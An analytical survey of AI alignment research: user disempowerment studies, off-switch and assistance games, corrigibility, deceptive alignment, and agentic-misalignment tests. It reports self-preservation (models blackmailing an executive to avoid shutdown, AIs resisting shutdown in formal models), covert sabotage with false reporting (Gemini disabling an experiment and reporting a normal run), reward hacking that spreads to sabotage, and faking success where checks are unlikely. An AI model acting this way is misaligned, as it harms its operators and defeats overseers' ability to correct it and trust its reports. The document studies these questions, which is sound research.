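A large study of related harms looked at a different company's product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which means that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in a summary:

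| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

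Conversations about false beliefs tended to get worse as they went on. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that somebody was watching them, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the users built more elaborate theories on each confirmation. When users handed over moral judgements or decisions, the pattern was usually stable, and they came back for the next verdict or message to send. Anthropic says its safeguards mainly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop across many of them.

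Among users who pressed a feedback button, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The share fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, often because they regretted a message Claude had drafted. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings. Ratings are therefore a poor warning of this harm, because the people most affected may not know that anything is wrong.

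Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, generated 32 responses to each, and used a preference model, which scores responses during training, to pick the best. Choosing by its scores barely changed the rate of disempowering responses. This is a better result than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, but the preference model still did little to discourage the behaviour.

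In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started giving feedback.

Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because users often ask for verdicts and scripts and accept them without question. Anthropic has an interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, and its observational study cannot show what the same people would have done if Claude had questioned them. Still, the pattern fits the system view well, since it required users to keep asking and Claude to keep complying.

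Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

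An early analysis suggested that voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for the amount of use. A revised analysis found no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions. Heavy use was associated with more emotional dependence and less socialising, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off than having none.

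A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide growing dependence among a few. These people used ChatGPT in late 2024, and a month is short compared with how long many people now use an assistant.

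### What counts as aligned when wishes change

If an AI helps to form the wishes it is meant to satisfy, there may be no fixed standard for judging the deployed system. Judging by the user's original wishes would count every change of mind as a failure, even when an assistant's suggestions lead someone to discover a love of opera. But if the final wishes are the standard, a system could succeed by making people want whatever it provides. Chen and colleagues recognise a related danger in their own proposal. An AI rewarded for good long-term results might withhold information from users, or make them more sceptical, to steer them towards those results.

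This objection applies to any definition of alignment that depends on what people want. It is therefore no reason to prefer the model view, because a model that tries to do what its user wants faces the same changing wishes.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond by judging how preferences change instead of which preferences people end up with. They point out that schools and public health campaigns also shape what people want, often with general approval. They also distinguish layers of preference, from passing urges to practical goals, personal identity and lasting values. A change in one layer can be judged partly by the others. For example, the user who now lets an assistant write every message may still value being a sincere friend, and may decide that the habit conflicts with that value.

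One of their tests is *reflective endorsement*, which asks whether people would stand by a new preference once they had thought about it and understood how it arose. Kirk and colleagues likewise want systems that help users notice patterns they would reject if they were aware of them. This test is weaker if the AI has influenced the reflection too, as it may have. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most people who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would probably have endorsed the change. Asking people before they start using an assistant, or after some weeks without it, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

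Another answer is to protect people's ability to revise their preferences. This requires knowing whether users can still get information elsewhere, manage without the assistant and stop using it, but not which preferences are right. Researchers could partly measure this, for instance by asking long-term users to write a difficult message unaided. But losing some abilities does people little harm. Sharma and colleagues do not consider it disempowering to lose the skill of navigating by the stars after getting GPS. Somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and a developer that decides this for its users also influences how they change.

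Part of the standard stays fixed. What a user wants does not affect whether their colleagues are part of a conspiracy, so an AI that confirms this delusion has failed even if the user comes to like it. The objection is stronger when there is no such fact to check, as when someone decides how much to rely on an assistant to maintain a friendship.

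## When an off switch works: a two-player model of human and AI

A mathematical model can set aside the problem of changing wishes by assuming that the user has one fixed goal, which the AI does not know at first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same score, which depends on how well they serve the human's goal, but only the human knows the goal. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. Later researchers often call such games *assistance games*.

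A solution to the game is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the highest average score. In one example, the players make office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot, having seen them, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. Suppose that θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips:

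| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two paperclips, but here that choice misleads the robot into inferring a strong preference. Making one of each earns the human 0.04 fewer points but lets the robot infer that the preference is weak. The robot follows the same strategy in both rows, so the difference in the total comes from how well the human teaches it, which makes alignment, in this formal sense, a property of the pair.

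However, the game also assumes that the robot itself tries to maximise the human's score, so by Christiano's definition it is aligned before the game begins. The two players still have to produce together the knowledge that lets the robot succeed.

### Acting, switching off or asking

An AI shows *deference* when it leaves a decision to a human, including the decision to switch the AI off. An AI with a goal has a reason not to defer because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Deference is narrower than *corrigibility*, the term Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015 to describe an AI that accepts correction. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, a corrigible AI must also avoid deceiving its programmers and tend to repair broken safety measures.

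Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision about one possible action. The AI can take the action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose that the flight-booking assistant is considering whether to charge the traveller's own card. The charge is worth +10 to the traveller with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. If the assistant asks, the traveller judges wrongly with probability *e*, perhaps by misreading the proposal. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth

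*10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10*

If the assistant defers, a good charge goes through when the traveller judges correctly, and a bad one goes through when the traveller judges wrongly. Deferring is therefore worth

*10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e*

When *p* is above one half, acting beats switching off, so the real choice is between acting and deferring. Deferring is better if 10*p* − 10*e* is more than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to

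*e < 1 − p*

The right-hand side is the probability that the charge is a mistake. The AI therefore defers only if the human errs less often than the AI expects to be wrong. (When *p* is below one half, it would otherwise switch itself off, and it defers only if *e* is below *p*.)

| Move | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Ask someone who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
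| Ask someone who errs 2% of the time | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Ask someone who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Ask someone who errs 45% of the time | 1.5 | 5 |

At *p* = 0.6, the AI defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. At *p* = 0.95, the limit is 5%.

Asking is valuable because the human's answer carries information. A human who never errs stops every bad action and no good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the advantage can be tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a hotel booking whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If being asked inconveniences the user by more than half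 a point, the AI should not ask.

Real people also make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human approves an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human errs about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but 45% of the time when only 1 point is. At *p* = 0.6, the AI would ask the human about the 10-point decision and make the 1-point decision itself.

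### The same switch in different hands

The example supports the system view because whether the same AI defers depends on who holds its off switch. At *p* = 0.6, the assistant defers to a traveller who errs 10% of the time and overrides one who errs 45% of the time. Overriding can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a lone toddler to preschool, and no parent would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

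Whether the AI defers also depends on the software between the two players. Neth points out that an AI may mishear "yes" as "no". Suppose the traveller errs 3% of the time and the speech recognition mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, in 3% of answers. The assistant then gets the wrong answer 5.8% of the time. At *p* = 0.95, it would still defer if only one of these errors were present, but not if both were.

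A single error rate does not distinguish between approving bad actions and rejecting good ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human make these two errors at different rates. Asking someone who approves everything is worth the same as acting without asking, because that person never stops any action, good or bad. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot, 15 of 21 people missed an error planted in a recommendation. If such people never reject a good proposal, asking them is worth about 3.1 at *p* = 0.6, compared with 2 for acting without asking. An AI can therefore have good reason to defer to people who miss most of its mistakes, so its deference alone does not show that the supervision works.

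The AI decides by its own estimates of *p* and *e*, whatever the true figures are, and this supports the model view. Suppose the traveller errs 10% of the time and the charge is welcome 60% of the time, but the assistant estimates that it is welcome 95% of the time. The assistant will act and earn 2 on average, when asking would have earned 5. If the true figure is 95% and the assistant estimates 60%, it will ask when it should act, and earn 8.5 instead of 9. Overconfidence is the worse error here, but designers cannot simply make an AI as unsure as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident AI would be ineffective.

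An AI that is certain gains nothing by deferring. When *p* is 1, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10*e*, so the two are equal if the human never errs, and otherwise acting is worth more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more realistic setting, where the AI must estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is imperfectly rational, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Certainty does no harm if the AI is right, but if the AI is wrong, the switch fails when the human needs it.

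The switch also fails if the AI has a goal of its own. Suppose the assistant values completing the booking at +10 whatever the traveller wants. Acting is worth 10 to it, while deferring is worth 10 times the probability that the traveller approves, or 6 if *p* is 0.6 and the traveller never errs. A wiser traveller would not help, because the traveller's judgement contains no information about what the assistant values.

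A well-designed system around such an AI might still control it. In the game, the AI can always act without approval, but software can often remove that option, for instance with a confirmation step like the one Summer Yue's agent needed. The AI's goal matters again if the AI can get around the check or mislead the person approving its actions.

### A mistake in the AI's goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the AI is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but its designers have made a programming error. The AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the AI calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which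 gives 2 or 54.

The faulty AI always takes the risky option, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It carries on even when ordered to shut down, because it calculates that carrying on is worth more than 0 whatever θ is. In 5% of all cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the other cases can't make up for this loss, and the human does better on average with no AI.

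Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| The software always obeys a shutdown order | The human earns 0.9 on average, unless the AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch |
| The AI gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a sound AI shuts down, and the human earns 0 |
| Shutting down earns the AI as much as it expects from carrying on | The result depends on whether avoiding the switch brings the AI a tiny cost or a tiny gain |

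The theorem about deference still holds despite this objection, because it assumes that the AI's beliefs are correct. But people want an off switch mainly for when such assumptions fail. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can check rigorously, and which works even if the rest of the AI is badly wrong. This moves part of the safeguard out of the AI's goal, as the system view would suggest. The AI must also have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey thinks designers could probably achieve within the cooperative framework.

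Another response is to help the AI notice that its picture of people is wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in simulations that a robot obeys too little if its model omits things people care about, and obeys more if the model includes things they don't. They therefore suggested giving robots more complex models than the robots seem to need. They also proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot goes on obeying. Carey objects that this test would miss some errors. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a similar bad one would predict the orders perfectly and afterwards could choose the bad action every time.

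### An AI that has learned all it can

Deference based on uncertainty may also fade as the AI learns. Milli and colleagues' simulated robots became less obedient over time, until they followed only the orders that were best for the human. If a robot has learned the right goal, this is an improvement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it could also be a disaster, and call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

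The entry *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong argues that an AI that defers because the human knows something about its goal could do better by finding out what the human knows and then acting alone. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now. In the flight case with *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, deferring is worth 5. If the assistant can put the switch out of reach, watch the traveller until it is sure whether the charge is welcome, and then decide, it can expect 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already called this an important limitation, because in their game the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the goal.

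The traveller also gets 6 instead of 5 in this example, because the assistant learns the truth. The danger comes from an AI that learns by a faulty rule. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once it has asked about the colour, it has nothing left to learn from people and no reason to let them stop it.

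In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the essay also prints, Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers ruled out the truth at the start. If an AI's picture of human goals were wrong by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell added that "keep watching" is an action that people might have reason to stop, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should ask about watching too.

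Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people can currently state, the AI would still be far from human values at that point. Nobody would need to switch off an AI that learned by a perfect rule, but it still would not let people do so.

According to the essay, the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a mistaken view of what people want that can't be corrected. Neither side offered evidence of how likely this is in a real system. But Russell accepts that an AI that can't learn more could simply act on its best estimate, so on both accounts uncertainty protects people only while the AI can still learn. After that, people's safety depends on the rule the AI used to learn, which is a property of the AI and not of whoever holds the switch.

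Some researchers would therefore make deference a goal in its own right, but this is hard to do well. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference at the top and the AI's task at the bottom. Under this scheme, learning more about the task would not weaken an AI's deference, but someone would still have to build the ranking into the AI.

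### Repeated decisions and private knowledge

The original game lasts one round, and the AI loses nothing by asking the human. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed these assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, an AI that receives a shutdown order after its first proposal can infer that the proposal was bad. It still has 99 rounds to find a better one, so it stays on and does nothing for the moment. The remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait". A shutdown order then means that no other proposal is worth trying either, so the AI has no reason to refuse.

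This remedy changes only the interface, but others involve a trade-off. People judge long plans badly, so Freedman and Gleave consider having the AI ask about one small step at a time. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. They are somewhat reassured that the disobedient AIs in their examples mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the human has rejected. This reassurance depends on the AI sharing the human's goal, so it does not extend to an AI with Carey's sign error.

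An AI can also have good reason to bypass a human who never makes a mistake and shares its goal completely. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the user knows. The code is of an older or newer type, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

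| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, they earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The pair's best strategy therefore includes some actions that the user has no chance to stop.

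The interface could remove this conflict. If the assistant's question also showed which type of code it had, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 with the assistant always asking. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. They also construct cases in which a partial improvement makes the AI defer less often, either because the human is better informed or because the AI can send one more message. All of this assumes that the AI reports truthfully, which it has reason to do because both players in the game want the same thing.

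### A goal that training can only influence

All these results concern what an AI would do if it had a certain goal and reasoned in a certain way. The designers of the games can stipulate both, but developers of language models cannot, because training influences a model's goals without specifying them. The essay on fully updated deference argues that training offers no natural place to insert uncertainty about human wishes. Russell replied that this difficulty applies only to AI based on deep learning, and the essay adds that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game.

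Researchers have made assistance games work on a larger scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an AI that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, where the user could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. But the possible goals in a video game are far easier to define than those of a person planning a trip or choosing a treatment.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AIs usually have settled goals, in which case the incentive to defer in the Off-Switch Game would seldom apply. It also reports Christiano's rival view that training could plausibly make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. In tests, current models differ in how they respond to shutdown, and these results bear on the dispute.

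A model with such a trained habit would not need to compare *e* with 1 − *p*, and might defer to people who err more often than it does. In the game this is a mistake, and Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is best only if the human is perfectly rational. They still recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, because an AI's understanding of what people want almost certainly contains errors that the AI may not be able to identify.

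## How a model's own goals limit what its surroundings can do

In the Off-Switch Game, an AI with a goal of its own gains nothing by deferring to a human. For real systems, proponents of the model view have to explain how a trained model could acquire a goal that nobody chose, and why the people and software around it could not make up for this.

### The argument from unintended aims

Training scores what a model does, and models with different aims can do the same things, so a good score does not identify the aim behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The mistake showed only when the coin was somewhere else.

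The argument then has three steps:

1. Training can leave a model with an aim that nobody intended, as long as that aim led to behaviour that scored well.
2. A model that understands its situation will behave well wherever good behaviour serves the aim. This may include every test and every supervised task.
3. New surroundings can change where good behaviour serves the aim. They do not change the aim, which is in the weights.

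Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In the extreme case, which they called "deceptive alignment", a model behaves well throughout training so that it can pursue something else later. Richard Ngo and colleagues applied the argument to modern training methods in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Joe Carlsmith, one of the people who take deceptive alignment most seriously, examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He put the chance that ordinary training would produce such a model, once models are capable of it, at roughly 25%.

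The three steps do not yet show that good surroundings are useless. Suppose a coding assistant cares only about its reviewers' approval, and it has a task it cannot complete. Admitting failure earns 6 points of approval. Faking success earns 10 if the reviewers miss the fake and nothing if they catch it. If they check a fraction *c* of tasks at random and recognise a fake with probability *s* when they check, faking is worth

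*10(1 − cs)*

The assistant admits failure when *cs*, the share of fakes that reviewers catch, is above 0.4. Reviewers who recognise every fake need to check just over 40% of tasks, and those who recognise half must check more than 80%. If they recognise fewer than 40%, the assistant fakes success even when they check everything.

So supervision can make a model with a bad aim behave well, up to the limit of what supervisors can recognise. But the calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which tasks they will check. If it can, it will do those tasks honestly and fake the rest, and the supervisors will see a perfect record.

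*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares such a model to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals and still passes every audit. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect the problem, which is true only because it defines the threat as a model that behaves correctly under evaluation. Real models may be less consistent, and researchers have caught a good deal of misbehaviour in tests.

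### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known tests come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

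The researchers then varied the situation. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans could be enough to produce harmful acts. With neither, the models almost always behaved harmlessly. When the instructions explicitly told the model not to endanger people or use anyone's private affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%.

A defender of the system view can point out that the same weights went from almost no harmful acts to a great many when only the emails changed. A defender of the model view can reply that companies routinely plan to replace software, and that a good assistant would not need a rule against blackmail, nor break one in more than a third of runs. Both are right about the figures. The result with the rule is more useful for choosing between the views, because a designer would try that sort of repair first.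 The rule prevented most of the blackmail but still left a rate that no employer would accept. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing email would probably have worked better but made the assistant much less useful.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that gaps in safety training were mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. When given an email inbox and a crisis, the model apparently treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. This disposition was unintended, but less purposeful than the one Hubinger and colleagues described.

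Kutasov and colleagues reduced the misbehaviour by changing the model's weights without changing the test scenarios. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, which lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples and seemed to carry over better to other situations.

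Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The training had nearly eliminated blackmail on the test but left some of whatever caused it.

Newer models still do similar things in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent and objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overrules it and restricts its permission to post in the team's discussion. Gemini reasons that cancelling the run would alert the team, so it plants a file that makes the experiment do nothing, then reports a normal, successful run.

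Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in nearly every run of this scenario, and did so secretly in more than half. Of the other eleven models, only one interfered secretly, and only once. Most of the others sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. The surroundings were the same for all twelve models, so the difference between secret and open interference must come largely from the models. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and might have found a different one that elicited similar behavior from another model.

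When the restricted permission closed one channel, Gemini found another, as the model view predicts a model with an aim will do. But before release, the leader in the published transcript asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the report had left out any changes, and Gemini admitted what it had done. This routine check revealed what the permissions had failed to prevent, though it would not have helped if the model had been willing to lie.

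### What a model learned from cheating

The blackmail experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed a bad disposition forming during training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit before a test could fail. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

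The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half its responses included reasoning about how to hide those goals and appear aligned.

Ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for chat answers that people rate highly, made the model behave well in chats. Much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have approved it.

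The researchers changed one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating in more than 99% of cases, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They think a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is the kind of AI that does forbidden things, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only how to pass the tests.

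The instruction was part of the scaffolding, but it changed the outcome by changing what the weights learned. After training, the model kept its disposition to sabotage in tasks and with tools it had not met before, and a company that installed it would have received that disposition whatever its own instructions said. The study therefore supports the model view about where the fault lies after training. It also supports the system view, because developers' choices about tasks and instructions produced the fault, and tests in one kind of setting did not reveal it in another. Højmark and colleagues add that giving permission to cheat is only a partial remedy, because it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

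### Whom a model is trying to please

In that study, the researchers inferred a general disposition from its spread. A more direct way to test for a suspected aim is to change what the model believes will achieve it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this for the aim of satisfying the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They call a model with this aim a reward-seeker. Normally nobody can distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that shares its developers' goals, because a good grader rewards the behaviour the developers want.

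The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leaders want. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers used documents instead of a simpler statement in the instructions because a capable model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised it as a test. The documents had to cover both parties because, in early trials that described the wishes of only one, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

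Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a programming task that it could complete only by using it. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run aimed at raising its abilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
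|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. This would make sense if training had already taught it to expect such a grader.

The same thing happened with choices of no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often than earlier ones. When the documents set users against leaders, or either of them against European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. A general readiness to obey whoever the documents mentioned would not produce this pattern. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. These versions also lacked safety training that the public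 version of o3 had.

The right-hand column is encouraging for a system designer because it shows that good supervision can get good behaviour from a reward-seeker. A late version that believed the grader wanted honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. As in the example of the reviewers, this depends on the model believing that somebody will reward the right thing. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to fail where supervision is absent, mistaken or no longer able to affect them, which is also where a designer would most like to rely on the model.

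### One test, two generations of model

If goals in the weights matter, changing the model while keeping the setting the same should sometimes make a large difference. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one example, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. In one of the company's test settings, which it had deliberately made less secure, Mythos 5 acted unsafely in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This drop, to less than a twelfth of the earlier rate, is much larger than most of the scaffolding effects in Gringras's experiment, though the tests have little in common.

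The comparison shows that much of the unsafe behaviour depended on the model. Different surroundings might still have prevented it, since the setting's weakness gave both models the opportunity. The comparison also does not show which aim or habit changed, because a new model differs from an old one in many ways.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. On the model view, any aims the model has are present in both products, and only the opportunities to act on them differ.

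### Aims or habits

"Goal" may overstate what these experiments found. People's goals tend to stay the same at the office and at home, but the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained behaved well in chats and badly as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Here the surroundings seem to have changed which character the model was playing, not just its opportunity to pursue an aim, contrary to the third step of the argument.

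Even in the same situation, the same model can act in opposite ways that no single goal explains very well. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asks an assistant to send investors a misleading notice. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent it and later removed the record of a suspicious payment. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then discovered the fraud and, against the founder's orders, warned the company's lawyer and the investors.

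Højmark and colleagues accept much of this objection. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, and expect a model to think about graders more in programming tasks that resemble its training than in ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that context-dependent kinds may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

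The view that alignment belongs to the model doesn't require the model to have goals, because a habit that comes with the weights also limits what a system can be. Goals are harder to contain, though. If a model misbehaves only when something triggers it, designers can remove the trigger once they find it, but a model pursuing a goal will look for another way when they block the first. Gemini's interference looks like the pursuit of a goal, since the model considered one method, rejected it because the team would notice, and found another. The effect of the AI's name looks like a habit. Most of the evidence falls between these two, and a single model may well have both habits and goals.

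### Staged scenes and real systems

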